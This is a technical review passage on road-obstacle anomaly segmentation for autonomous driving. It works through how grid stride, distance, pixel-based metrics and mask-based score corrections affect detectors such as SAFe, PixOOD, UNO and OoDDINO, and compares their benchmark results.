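| 25 m | 27 pixels | 100% | 432 | yes |
| 50 m | 14 pixels | 72% | 226 | yes |
| 75 m | 9 pixels | 32% | 59 | yes |
| 100 m | 7 pixels | 18% | 36 | no |

In this model, the box's score falls below the threshold of 46.2 at about 84 m. Detecting the box half of the time at 100 m would require a threshold of about 35, which roughly a third of ordinary road vectors exceed. Even 46.2 is too low for a practical detector, because 5% of road vectors exceed it, which would produce about 410 false positives in an image whose 8,192 cells were all road. If only 0.1% of road vectors may exceed the threshold, the detection range shrinks to about 73 m.

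These ranges assume that the box falls inside one cell. If it sits on the corner where four cells meet, each cell gets a quarter of it, and at 50 m that quarter again covers only 18% of a cell. The detector then misses a box that it would have caught a few pixels to the left. This happens in about 6% of positions at 50 m, and the box exceeds the threshold in every position only below about 42 m.

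Halving the stride doubles all these distances but requires four times as many feature vectors. Enlarging the image has the same effect on the grid, although it adds no detail.

### Why distant known objects look anomalous

Distance also causes known classes to share cells. With a camera 1.2 m above a flat road, the row of cells just below the horizon covers all the road beyond about 170 m, and the next row covers the stretch from 85 to 170 m. Cars, poles, people and kerbs in those stretches share a few cells with the road and whatever is behind them.

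A pedestrian 50 cm wide at 100 m is 11 pixels wide in the image, so even a well-placed cell is only 71% person. If the background is road, the cell's expected squared distance to the person class is about 53, which is above the threshold. The box at the same distance scored 36, so the detector ranks an ordinary pedestrian as more anomalous than a real obstacle, and no threshold can correct that order. A cell divided equally among three known classes scores even higher. If the class means are all 20 apart, its expected squared distance to each of them is 144, compared with 116 for an even blend of two.

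A real network could strongly encode a small object's presence even if it covers few pixels. A density model trained on distant pedestrians could also learn to treat features that mix pedestrian and background as normal. SAFe's purity filter removes most of these mixed features from its training data, so SAFe can't learn them this way.

Angus and colleagues found high softmax entropy at the far end of a road, which fits the blending account, but this comes from a single image, and softmax entropy isn't a density score. They suggest that distant objects, shadows and occlusion partly explain why detection is so much worse for pixels than for whole images. These disturb individual pixels but hardly affect the classification of a whole image.

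### What the small-object test sets show

Blum and colleagues partly blamed small objects for the weak results on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but the object sizes that Chan and colleagues list suggest that the stride is only part of the problem. The average object in the validation set covers 0.13% of the image, about the area of a 52 × 52 pixel square or eleven stride-16 cells. In LostAndFound-NoKnown the average is 0.08%, or about 41 × 41 pixels. A 30 cm box would appear at these sizes from only 13 to 17 m away. But the standard deviations are about twice the averages, so a few large objects raise the averages and many objects must be considerably smaller.

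More recent results also point to a weakness on this set. Delić and colleagues report the following APs for SAFe and PixOOD without post-processing, and compare them with UNO, a detector that scores whole predicted regions and trains with proxy anomalies.

| Method | Road Anomaly | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 89.7% | 97.5% | 60.4% |
| PixOOD | 66.4% | 96.6% | 40.6% |
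| UNO | 88.5% | 98.0% | 81.8% |

SAFe and UNO score nearly the same on the first two sets, but SAFe scores 21 points below UNO on Lost and Found. Object size is a plausible cause of this gap, but UNO's proxy training and the unfamiliar German side streets could also contribute. The low share of anomalous pixels can't explain the gap, because it is the same for both methods.

Chan and colleagues broke their results down by object size and found that all the methods they tested tend to struggle more with smaller anomalies. They also ran tests on a dataset of very small obstacles, which cover 0.03% of the image on average. The best method, which compares each image with a synthetic copy, missed 1,100 of the 1,203 obstacles even under the most lenient criterion. Many of these images are dark or blurred because the dataset is meant for cars that also have a laser scanner, so size isn't the only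 difficulty.

### Do finer or combined feature maps help?

A layer can fail on a small object because its grid is too coarse or because its vectors have lost local detail. Combining layers can help with lost detail even if the grid stays the same. SAFe's ablation tests such combinations, with a separate flow for each feature map. The figures are averages over the three validation sets in the table above.

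| Feature maps | Stride | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, layer 17 | 16 | 65.1% | 7.9% |
| Transformer, last layer | 16 | 77.5% | 3.4% |
| Both transformer layers | 16 | 77.2% | 3.9% |
| Two ConvNeXt stages | 16 and 32 | 75.9% | 4.8% |
| Last transformer layer and two ConvNeXt stages | 16 and 32 | 82.5% | 3.4% |

Adding the two convolutional stages to the last transformer layer raises AP by 5 points and leaves FPR95 unchanged. Adding the earlier transformer layer doesn't help. Delić and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's image-wide receptive field, which makes its layers more redundant, whereas the convolutional stages add local information.

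These maps all have a stride of 16 or more, so the gain can't come from a finer grid. At 50 m, the box fills at most 18% of one cell in the stride-32 map.

The averages also don't show whether small objects benefit. The average gain of 5 points over three sets could have come entirely from Lost and Found, whose AP would then have risen 15 points, from about 45% to 60%, or mostly from the large animals in Road Anomaly. AP for each set before and after adding the convolutional stages would help to settle this, and AP for each range of object sizes would help more.

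The best transformer layer seems to depend on the detector. Hölle and colleagues tested their ratio classifier on six of the 24 layers of DINOv2, the predecessor of SAFe's transformer. Layers 16 and 21 worked best. Layers 1, 6 and 12 lacked semantic content, and the last layer was also less informative. The researchers conclude that the better layers balance spatial detail with meaning. In SAFe, however, the last layer is 12 points better than layer 17. The two studies use different transformers and scores, so it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement.

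### What AP and FPR95 leave out

AP and FPR95 count pixels, so distant obstacles have little weight in either. Suppose ten of the 30 cm boxes stand at 10 m intervals from 10 to 100 m. Together they cover about 7,140 pixels, and the box at 10 m accounts for 65% of them. The four boxes from 70 to 100 m cover only 269 pixels, or 3.8%.

A detector that finds the six nearest boxes perfectly and misses the other four has missed 40% of the obstacles, but its pixel recall is still above 95%. Its FPR95 can therefore be zero, and the four misses lower its AP by at most 3.8 points.

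The imbalance is even larger on AnomalyTrack, where the anomalies range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. The largest one has as much weight in AP as 7,240 anomalies of the smallest size.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

To score connected regions, or components, Chan and colleagues first turn the score map into a mask by choosing the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). They then compare every true component k with the union P of all the predicted components that touch it:

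sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Here A contains the pixels of all other true components. Removing them avoids a penalty when one prediction covers two neighbouring objects. For example, if one predicted rectangle covers two equal objects with a narrow gap between them, each object has an ordinary overlap score of about 0.50 but an sIoU of about 0.99.

An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted component counts as a false positive if the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous is τ or less. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false components, the summary score is

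F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

Chan and colleagues average the component-level F1 score over eleven values of the threshold τ, from 0.25 to 0.75. This score gives a toy on the road the same weight as a truck.

These are their results on ObstacleTrack, which contains 388 obstacles. "Maximized entropy" is a segmenter trained with COCO images to make uncertain predictions for unfamiliar objects.

| Score | AP | Found at τ = 0.25 | Found at τ = 0.75 | False components at τ = 0.25 |
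|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 133 | 16 | 1,494 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.9% | 95 | 3 | 1,101 |
| Fishyscapes flow | 0.8% | 243 | 18 | 10,972 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.1% | 252 | 141 | 151 |

The Fishyscapes flow finds almost as many obstacles at the lenient threshold as maximized entropy does, but it also produces 34 false components per image and has an AP of only 0.8%. The Mahalanobis distance has a much higher AP and far fewer false components, but it misses three quarters of the obstacles. Both density scores also outline objects poorly, since very few obstacles still count as found at τ = 0.75.

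#### PixOOD's coarse outlines

A coarse grid is likely to produce poor outlines. If a detector flags exactly one stride-16 cell for the box at 50 m, the sIoU is at most 0.72. If the box straddles two cells and the detector flags both, the maximum falls to 0.36, and with four cells it falls to 0.18. Enlarging the score map with smooth interpolation changes these numbers but can't restore the true outline.

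PixOOD computes a grid of vectors, one for each image patch, and its transformer's architecture fixes the patch size, according to Vojíř and colleagues. Delić and colleagues say this limits how well PixOOD localizes small anomalies. They don't test the claim directly, but the figures Shoeb and colleagues collected for LostAndFound-NoKnown support it. Average precision of components is the share of each predicted component that is truly anomalous, averaged over all predicted components.

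| Method | AP | Average sIoU | Average precision of components | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 85.1% | 30.2% | 78.5% | 44.4% |
| FlowEneDet | 79.8% | 43.8% | 52.8% | 48.1% |
| DenseHybrid, real negatives | 78.7% | 46.9% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Fishyscapes flow | 61.7% | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% |

PixOOD has the highest AP of the four but the lowest sIoU. Its predictions are mostly correct, but they miss many objects or cover only parts of them. A threshold too strict for small objects would produce the same pattern, so the patch size may not be the only cause.

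PixOOD can perform well on small objects. Its AP is 88.9% on ObstacleTrack, where the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, but only 68.9% on AnomalyTrack, where the average anomaly covers 4.12%. The ObstacleTrack evaluation ignores everything beside the road, which removes many potential false alarms.

#### The filter for small predictions

Component metrics are also biased against small regions, because the default procedure, before counting, deletes predicted components smaller than 50 pixels on ObstacleTrack and 500 pixels on AnomalyTrack. In images from the Cityscapes camera, the 30 cm box covers 46 pixels at 100 m, so the ObstacleTrack limit would delete even a perfect prediction of it. The AnomalyTrack limit would delete such a prediction beyond about 30 m.

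Shoeb and colleagues object that this filter undermines a main advantage of segmentation, detecting small things, and hides scattered false alarms. The results of Chan and colleagues show both effects. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images at τ = 0.5, the Mahalanobis distance detects 41 of 165 objects without the filter and 33 with it. The filter also cuts false components from 4,009 to 147, which raises F1 from 1.9% to 19.1%. Most of the small components are therefore false alarms, but deleting them also removes about a fifth of the detected objects.

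The filter is optional, and participants may submit their own masks. With the default setting, an isolated anomaly of 122 pixels, the smallest size on AnomalyTrack, cannot count as found. The filter keeps only components of at least 500 pixels, so the sIoU is at most 122/500 = 0.244, which is below the lowest threshold of 0.25.

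## Which corrections remove these false alarms, and what do they cost?

Density detectors score every location separately, so a strip of blended features along a kerb can score as high as a real obstacle. Several groups correct the scores afterwards by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, averaging the scores within object outlines, or checking whether a flagged region stands out from the road surface. These corrections often raise AP considerably, but most can also delete a small obstacle.

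### Standardizing, suppressing and smoothing

Jung and colleagues designed Standardized Max Logits for a segmenter's highest class score ("logit" is another word for a raw class score). The method has three steps and needs no retraining:

1. Standardize the scores. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the highest class score L over all training pixels that the segmenter assigns to c. A new pixel assigned to c then gets the score (L − μ_c) / σ_c, and a low value marks an anomaly.
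2. Suppress the boundaries. Mark a strip 8 pixels wide, four on each side, along every border between predicted classes. Pixels at the outer edge of the strip take the average score of their neighbours outside it. The strip then narrows by one pixel on each side, and after four rounds every pixel in it has a new score.
3. Smooth the scores. Replace each score with a weighted average of 7 × 7 sampling points, spaced six pixels apart, with Gaussian weights.

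(The printed formula for step 2 applies the full width to each side, but then the 3 × 3 averaging window would never reach the innermost pixels.)

The first step, standardization, matters because typical scores differ between classes. Suppose the highest score averages 12 on road and 6 on trains, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A crate labelled as road with a score of 8 then looks more normal than an ordinary train pixel with a score of 6. After standardization, the crate scores −2 and the train pixel scores 0, so the crate correctly ranks as more anomalous.

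On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, boundary suppression adds 4 points of AP to the standardized score, and smoothing adds another 5. This brings the complete method to 36.6% AP in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Boundary suppression also lowers FPR95 by about one point, while smoothing hardly changes it. On the hidden test set, the complete method has an AP of 31.1% and an FPR95 of 21.5%.

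Smoothing can make distant obstacles harder to detect. At 50 m, a 30 cm box is about 14 pixels wide, and smoothing leaves 78% of the difference between the score at its centre and the road's score. At 100 m, the box is about 7 pixels wide and only 16% of the difference remains, which equals the filter's weight on the centre pixel.

Boundary suppression is safer because pixels on each side of a border get their new scores from that same side. It can still erase a thin obstacle if the obstacle lies within four pixels of the kerb and the segmenter labels it as road.

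#### Would it work on density scores?

There appears to be no published test of these steps on a Gaussian or flow density. Standardization should carry over well. If the features of class c follow its fitted Gaussian, D² has a mean of d and a variance of 2d, so standardizing the NLL within the class gives

(D² − d) / √(2d)

The volume term, ½ log det S_c, disappears, which would remove the marginal density's tendency to give higher anomaly scores to classes with varied appearance.

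The boundary step would probably need new settings for density detectors, because Jung and colleagues used a segmenter with stride 8, while most density detectors work at stride 16 or coarser. If the strip of blended features is wider than 8 pixels, the scores just outside the suppression strip are also too high, and the procedure copies them into the strip.

### Averaging within object masks

Delić and colleagues refine SAFe's density scores with SAM3, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a point or a short text indicates. The first part of the procedure averages the scores within each outline, and the second suppresses known surfaces:

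1. Give SAM3 a regular grid of points. It returns a set of masks M₁, M₂ and so on, which may overlap. Each mask gives every pixel a probability of belonging to one object or surface.
2. For each mask, average the anomaly score over the pixels with a probability above 0.5. This gives a mask score s_n.
3. Give each pixel the weighted average of the mask scores, Σ s_n M_n / Σ M_n.
4. Prompt SAM3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky". Set every pixel in the resulting masks to the lowest score in the image.

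If a pixel has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to a mask with score 8, and 0.3 of belonging to a mask with score 2, its new score is (0.9 × 8 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 6.5.

Averaging weakens false alarms at the edges of large objects. If a car 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels high scores 10 in a 4-pixel strip just inside its outline and 0 elsewhere, the strip covers 12% of the car and the average is only 1.2. A pole 8 pixels wide consists almost entirely of such strips, so its average stays near 10 and the false alarm remains. The text prompts don't help with the pole either, because they cover only five background surfaces.

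Delić and colleagues tested the two parts on three detectors. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Detector | Correction | Road Anomaly | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | none | 89.7 / 7.6 | 97.5 / 0.2 | 60.4 / 2.5 |
| SAFe | averaging | 92.7 / 7.7 | 99.6 / 0.004 | 77.2 / 6.7 |
| SAFe | averaging and suppression | 93.7 / 5.8 | 99.6 / 0.004 | 81.3 / 11.0 |
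| PixOOD | none | 66.4 / 27.9 | 96.6 / 0.2 | 40.6 / 8.9 |
| PixOOD | averaging | 72.3 / 25.1 | 94.1 / 1.3 | 66.5 / 13.0 |
| PixOOD | averaging and suppression | 77.8 / 14.9 | 95.9 / 0.5 | 73.1 / 5.2 |
| UNO | none | 88.5 / 7.4 | 98.0 / 0.04 | 81.8 / 1.3 |
| UNO | averaging | 88.1 / 9.1 | 99.4 / 0.01 | 88.7 / 2.7 |
| UNO | averaging and suppression | 88.6 / 7.6 | 99.4 / 0.01 | 89.1 / 1.1 |

The largest gains in AP are on Lost and Found, where PixOOD gains 32.5 points and SAFe gains 20.9. Averaging alone can make results worse, as it does for PixOOD on Static, and it worsens FPR95 for all three detectors on Lost and Found. Delić and colleagues explain that a mask can spread a few high scores over a whole normal region. They didn't test suppression without averaging, so the table doesn't show whether the text prompts, which take less compute, would be enough.

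#### How AP and FPR95 can both rise

On Lost and Found, SAFe's AP rises from 60.4% to 81.3%, but its FPR95 worsens from 2.5% to 11.0%. AP improves because most obstacles have their own mask, and averaging within it gives the whole object a high score. FPR95, however, depends on the few obstacle pixels with the lowest scores.

Suppression can only lower scores, so it can't create new false alarms at a fixed threshold. FPR95 rose from 6.7% to 11.0% in this step, so the threshold for 95% recall must have fallen, which happens only if the scores of some anomalous pixels drop. The text masks must therefore have covered parts of some obstacles.

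These pixels have little influence on AP, because the last 5% of recall can never contribute more than 5 points to it.

Delić and colleagues think the gain in AP makes up for the higher FPR95. That looks like a poor trade for a vehicle that must find nearly every obstacle. In a 1,024 × 2,048 image, an FPR95 of 11.0% means about 230,000 falsely flagged pixels, compared with about 52,000 at 2.5%.

The same suppression improves FPR95 for UNO and PixOOD. The text masks depend only on the image, so they should be the same for all three detectors, and they probably cover less than 5% of the anomalous pixels. UNO can still reach 95% recall from the remaining obstacle pixels with few extra false positives. SAFe apparently gives low scores to some obstacle pixels outside the masks, so its threshold has to be lowered much further to recover them.

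SAFe is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds to process an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels on an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation graphics card. Mask refinement takes about 5.8 seconds, or 75% of that time.

### Scoring whole segments

In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) start from segments instead of scoring pixels. They prompt the original SAM with a grid of points, then discard poor masks, duplicates and masks outside the region of interest. For each remaining mask, they take a vector of 2,048 numbers from SAM's mask decoder.

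The method then computes the likelihood ratio of two densities, one for obstacles and one for free road. A segment counts as an obstacle if the ratio exceeds one, so the threshold needs no tuning on validation images. Each density comes from 10,000 reference segments in an internal collection that a test vehicle recorded in cities and on highways, with obstacles labelled. The method therefore needs examples of real obstacles, whereas SAFe's flows learn only from normal scenes.

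Shoeb and colleagues estimated the densities with either a mixture of 50 Gaussians with diagonal covariances or a normalizing flow. They also tried replacing the densities with the average similarity to the five nearest reference vectors. In the table, component precision and F1 measure performance on whole regions instead of pixels.

| Density estimate | ObstacleTrack AP / FPR95 | ObstacleTrack F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown component precision | LostAndFound-NoKnown F1 |
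|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.0 / 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 95.9 | 72.6 |
| Gaussian mixture | 91.9 / 0.2 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 69.2 |
| Flow | 77.1 / 33.7 | 62.7 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 61.0 |

With nearest neighbours, F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is almost 11 points higher than the 61.8% of NFlowJS, the best earlier method in the comparison. On ObstacleTrack, F1 is less than one point higher than UNO's. Pixel-level AP is lower than that of the best pixel methods on both datasets.

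The flow separated the training segments best but generalized worst. This looks like overfitting, which is to be expected with fewer than five reference vectors per dimension.

This design should avoid many boundary false alarms because a strip of blended pixels along a kerb rarely forms its own segment. However, an obstacle without its own segment counts as free road by default. Shoeb and colleagues report that this happens to more than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound-NoKnown. They give no FPR95 for that set because the method never reaches 95% recall.

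### Boxes with two thresholds

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) first looks for anomalous objects and then classifies the pixels. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, draws boxes around possible anomalies. In parallel, a frozen detector such as residual pattern learning (RPL) gives every pixel an anomaly score. A small network then predicts two thresholds for the image, one for pixels inside the boxes and one for pixels outside.

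Suppose the threshold is 0.5 inside detected boxes and 0.75 outside them. A crate pixel and a kerb pixel may both score 0.65, but only the crate pixel counts as anomalous, because it lies in a box. An obstacle that the box detector misses can still be found if its score exceeds 0.75.

Grounding DINO finds few unusual objects on its own, so Liu and colleagues also feed it three maps from a segmenter: the predicted classes, the softmax entropy, and the gap between the highest class probabilities. They train these additions on synthetic anomalies. Their ablation measures each part's contribution (AP, then FPR95, in percent).

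| Configuration | Road Anomaly | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL alone | 71.6 / 17.7 | 88.6 / 7.2 | 96.9 / 0.09 |
| Everything outside the boxes counts as normal | 63.3 / 28.5 | 75.5 / 21.3 | 77.1 / 15.3 |
| Two thresholds | 76.6 / 12.6 | 89.1 / 6.5 | 97.1 / 0.08 |
| Uncertainty maps for the box detector | 85.1 / 9.6 | 88.9 / 6.7 | 97.1 / 0.07 |
| Both additions | 87.1 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 0.05 |

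In the second row, a hard filter that discards everything outside the boxes lowers RPL's AP on ObstacleTrack by almost 20 points, because it deletes any obstacle that has no box. Either better boxes or a second threshold recovers the lost AP.

The box detector still does worst on small objects. With all three maps, its average precision for boxes on ObstacleTrack is 0.465 for small objects, 0.850 for medium ones and 0.870 for large ones.

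The gains also depend on the pixel detector. On the AnomalyTrack benchmark, adding OoDDINO to RbA improves FPR95 from 11.6% to 7.7% but lowers AP from 90.9% to 85.6%. Liu and colleagues tested four pixel detectors, none of which scores features with a Gaussian or a flow.

The complete system has 660 million parameters, compared with 168 million for RPL alone. Speed falls from 4.56 to 3.51 images per second.

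### Checking candidates against depth

A manhole cover, a painted arrow and a shadow can all look unusual, but they lie flat on the road. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use this to filter out false alarms. Their anomaly score isn't a feature density. They ask SAM2, the predecessor of SAM3, to outline the road and count pixels with low road confidence as possible obstacles. The later steps could be applied to any thresholded score map:

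1. Mark three points near the bottom of the image as road and two near the top as not road, and restrict SAM2 to the lower 70% of the image. The chosen mask must touch the bottom edge and cover more than 10% of the image.
2. Keep the pixels with a road probability below 0.5, and group touching pixels into regions.
3. Fill the holes in the road mask and widen it by 10 pixels, which absorbs thin false alarms along kerbs.
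4. Delete regions smaller than 200 pixels. Also delete regions of at least 500 pixels that touch the bottom edge, because they usually show the car's own bonnet.
5. Estimate a depth value for every pixel from the single image with a network called Depth Anything V2, and rescale the values to between 0 and 1.
6. Compare the median depth inside each region with the median depth of a ring of road around it. Delete the region if the two differ by less than 0.001.

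The ring is necessary because the road's depth changes from the bottom of the image to the horizon. On a perfectly flat road, inverse distance changes linearly from row to row, so a flat marking and a ring centred on it have the same median inverse distance. All parts of an upright box are at nearly the same distance, while the road visible beside its upper half is farther away.

Suppose the depth value is proportional to inverse distance and equals 1 at 5 m, and the camera is 1.2 m above the road. A 30 cm box at 50 m then has a value of 0.100, and the road visible beside its middle has 0.0875. The difference of 0.0125 is well above the limit of 0.001, so the filter keeps the box. But neighbouring image rows of road differ by about 0.0018, so the filter also keeps a flat marking if its ring is off-centre by just over half a pixel. With these settings, the filter should rarely delete a real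 obstacle, but it may keep many flat false alarms.

Varghese and colleagues measured component-level F1 after each stage on LostAndFound and on SOS, a set of video sequences with street obstacles.

| Stage | SOS | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Widened road mask | 2.9% | 48.9% |
| Bonnet removed | 2.9% | 49.1% |
| Small regions removed | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Depth check | 33.7% | 49.6% |

On SOS, the size limit brings the largest gain, and the depth check adds another 10.6 points. On LostAndFound, the depth check adds only 0.7 points, and the size limit slightly lowers F1, probably because it deletes some real obstacles along with the noise. With the Cityscapes camera, a 30 cm box covers fewer than 200 pixels beyond about 48 m.

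The filter can also delete flat hazards such as debris or spills. Varghese and colleagues argue that these are usually less dangerous than objects that stick up from the road. The method does not cover anomalies beside the road. On AnomalyTrack, where anomalies can appear anywhere, its AP is 14.6%, about what random scores would achieve.

### When the mask swallows the obstacle

All the mask-based methods need an outline that separates the obstacle from the road. If a road mask includes the obstacle, SAFe's averaging gives the obstacle and the road the same score. A 30 cm box at 100 m covers 46 pixels. Even if each scores 40 points above the road, together they raise the average of a 500,000-pixel road mask by only 0.004. Text suppression then sets the box to the lowest score in the image, even if the density model had detected it.

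A regular grid of prompts is more likely to miss small objects because they can fall between its points. With 32 × 32 points on an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, neighbouring points are 64 pixels apart horizontally and 32 vertically. A 14 × 14-pixel box contains a point in about 10% of positions, and a 7 × 7-pixel box in about 2%. Shoeb and colleagues blame these gaps for the obstacles their method missed.

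They suggest placing prompts only where a detector is uncertain, but point out that this would miss any obstacle the detector confidently mistakes for road. UGainS, an earlier method, already prompts SAM this way. On Lost and Found, its average precision for separate objects is 27.1%, compared with 32.6% for SAFe, which uses a regular grid of prompts. The two methods also use different anomaly scores and versions of SAM, so this comparison doesn't show which prompts are better.

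An obstacle close to the camera can also cause problems if it covers one of the three road points that Varghese and colleagues place at the bottom of the image, because that point then prompts SAM2 to treat the obstacle as road.

A road mask can also remove real obstacles. Zheng and colleagues multiply the anomaly scores by a road mask from the segmenter to remove false alarms on vegetation and buildings. If the segmenter labels a crate as car, the mask has a hole there, and the multiplication sets the crate's score to zero. Zheng and colleagues try to fill such holes by shrinking and then widening the mask, but filling a hole requires widening the mask first.

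The full method, SOTA, avoids some of this damage by also passing the original scores to SAM. On Lost and Found, using only the original scores as prompts gave an AP of 73.0% and an FPR95 of 5.6%. Adding the plain road mask as a second prompt lowered AP to 69.4% but improved FPR95 to 4.6%. Replacing the plain mask with the road-restricted scores raised AP to 74.9%.

Keeping the original score also worked for OoDDINO, which only applies a different threshold to pixels outside the boxes. SAFe could similarly subtract a fixed amount from the score inside the text masks, so that an obstacle with a very high density score would still stand out. Delić and colleagues didn't test this.

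### Assumptions and speed

The times below come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Correction | What it assumes about the scene | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary suppression and smoothing | Predicted class borders lie close to real ones, and obstacles are larger than the filter's spacing | negligible extra time |
| SAFe's masks and text prompts | SAM3 outlines each obstacle, and the five known surfaces contain none | 7.7 s in total |
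| Segment-level ratio | SAM outlines each obstacle, and obstacles resemble the reference obstacles more than free road | no figure |
| OoDDINO | A box contains the obstacle, or its score exceeds the outer threshold | 0.28 s in total |
| SOTA | Relevant anomalies lie on or near the road | 0.27 to 0.37 s in total |
| Road mask and depth | The camera faces forwards, the road reaches the bottom of the image, and obstacles stand out from it | no figure |

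At 50 km/h, a car travels 107 m in the 7.7 seconds SAFe takes to process an image. The simple blending model could still detect a 30 cm box at 84 m, but a car at that distance would pass the box before SAFe finished. Without mask refinement, SAFe still takes about 1.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 m. In its current form, SAFe is better suited to analyzing recorded drives than to live detection.

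OoDDINO and SOTA take long enough for a car at that speed to travel 4 to 5 m. Liu and colleagues suggest processing only selected frames, which saves computation but delays the detection of anything that appears between them. SOTA's times were measured on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card, and a vehicle's computer may well be slower.

Boundary suppression and smoothing are the easiest corrections to run in a moving vehicle, since they need only the segmenter's predictions and some local averaging. Their effect on a density score would still need to be measured, preferably with separate results for small obstacles.

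## How accurate are the scores on other roads and against other methods?

Feature-density scores now match the best detectors of other kinds on SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose two tracks show roads quite unlike those in Cityscapes. Early density scores did poorly on this benchmark. The newer detectors have better features, different density models and object masks that correct the scores, any of which could have contributed to the improvement.

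### Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

Each result below gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. The backbone is the network that supplies the features. The test labels are private, so the benchmark computes the scores. The fourth column shows who ran the detector. RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a segmenter that predicts whole regions.

| Method | Backbone | Proxy anomalies | Run by | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack |
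|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | WideResNet-38 | none | benchmark team | – | 20.9 / 13.1 |
| Fishyscapes flow | ResNet-101 | none | benchmark team | – | 0.8 / 46.4 |
| NFlowJS | LDN-121 | generated by a flow | authors | 56.9 / 34.7 | 85.6 / 0.4 |
| FlowEneDet | SegFormer-B2 | none (void pixels and errors) | authors | – | 73.7 / 1.0 |
| FlowCLAS | DINOv2-L, tuned on Cityscapes | COCO objects | authors | 94.3 / 6.6 | 94.2 / 0.1 |
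| SAFe | DINOv3 ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L | none | authors | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | none | authors | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| RbA | Mask2Former | yes | authors | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| UNO | Mask2Former | yes | authors | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |

The rows with a dash come from a comparison by Gudovskiy and colleagues that covers only the ObstacleTrack. They list GMMSeg on Fishyscapes but not on this benchmark.

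The first two rows are of historical interest. On ObstacleTrack, the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence on the same segmenter by only about five points of AP. The Fishyscapes flow failed almost completely there but reached 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance (55.0%) and softmax confidence (30.1%). Shoeb and colleagues point out that LostAndFound-NoKnown shares its lighting, camera settings and region with Cityscapes, while ObstacleTrack differs considerably. The flow probably fitted German streets so closely that it rated other road surfaces as improbable.

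At the time, training with proxy anomalies improved accuracy much more than using a Gaussian density score. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) compared several scores on one DeepLabv3+ network. On LostAndFound, the Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 48% and softmax entropy had 46%. Retraining the network to be uncertain on COCO images, the proxy anomalies, raised the AP of softmax entropy to 76%.

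The differences among the newest detectors are too small to rank them. SAFe leads RbA by 0.4 points on ObstacleTrack, which contains only 31 distinct obstacles. Lee and colleagues list RbA's AP on this track as 91.8%, while Delić and colleagues list it as 95.1%, presumably for different versions. On AnomalyTrack, UNO has a slightly higher AP than SAFe and half the FPR95.

SAFe's clearer advantage is that it needs no proxy anomalies. Without proxy anomalies, RbA has an AP of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on ObstacleTrack. But SAFe's scores also depend on its SAM3 masks, which raised its average AP on the three validation sets from 82.5% to 91.5%. SAFe has no SegmentMeIfYouCan result without the masks.

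### Better densities or better features?

Delić and colleagues kept the design of a single flow fixed and changed the encoder. Their results are averages over Road Anomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets, without masks.

| Encoder | Pre-training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, a transformer | ImageNet labels | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network | ImageNet labels | 51.9% | 17.7% |
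| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3, no labels | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| ViT-L, a transformer | DINOv2, no labels | 74.3% | 8.8% |
| ViT-L | DINOv3, no labels | 77.5% | 3.4% |

AP rises by 50 points from the first row to the last, but Swin-L and ViT-L differ in architecture as well as training. The two ConvNeXt-L rows are a fairer comparison, with a gain of 16.8 points. Changes to the flow had smaller effects. Class conditioning added 10.7 points, replacing plain layers in the coupling networks with gated ones added 4.0, and going from 12 to 16 steps added 2.2.

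Swin-L's features seem to contain the necessary information, despite its low result. Lee and colleagues also tested a Swin-L trained on ImageNet in FlowCLAS, without mask smoothing. It reached an AP of 83.6% on Road Anomaly and 84.5% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where DINOv2-L without tuning reached 85.2%. FlowCLAS has a different kind of flow and learns from pasted objects, so it can evidently use features on which a flow trained only on normal images does poorly. DINOv2-L, the stronger encoder, was still better at high recall, with an FPR95 on Lost and Found of 0.7%, compared with 12.2% for Swin-L.

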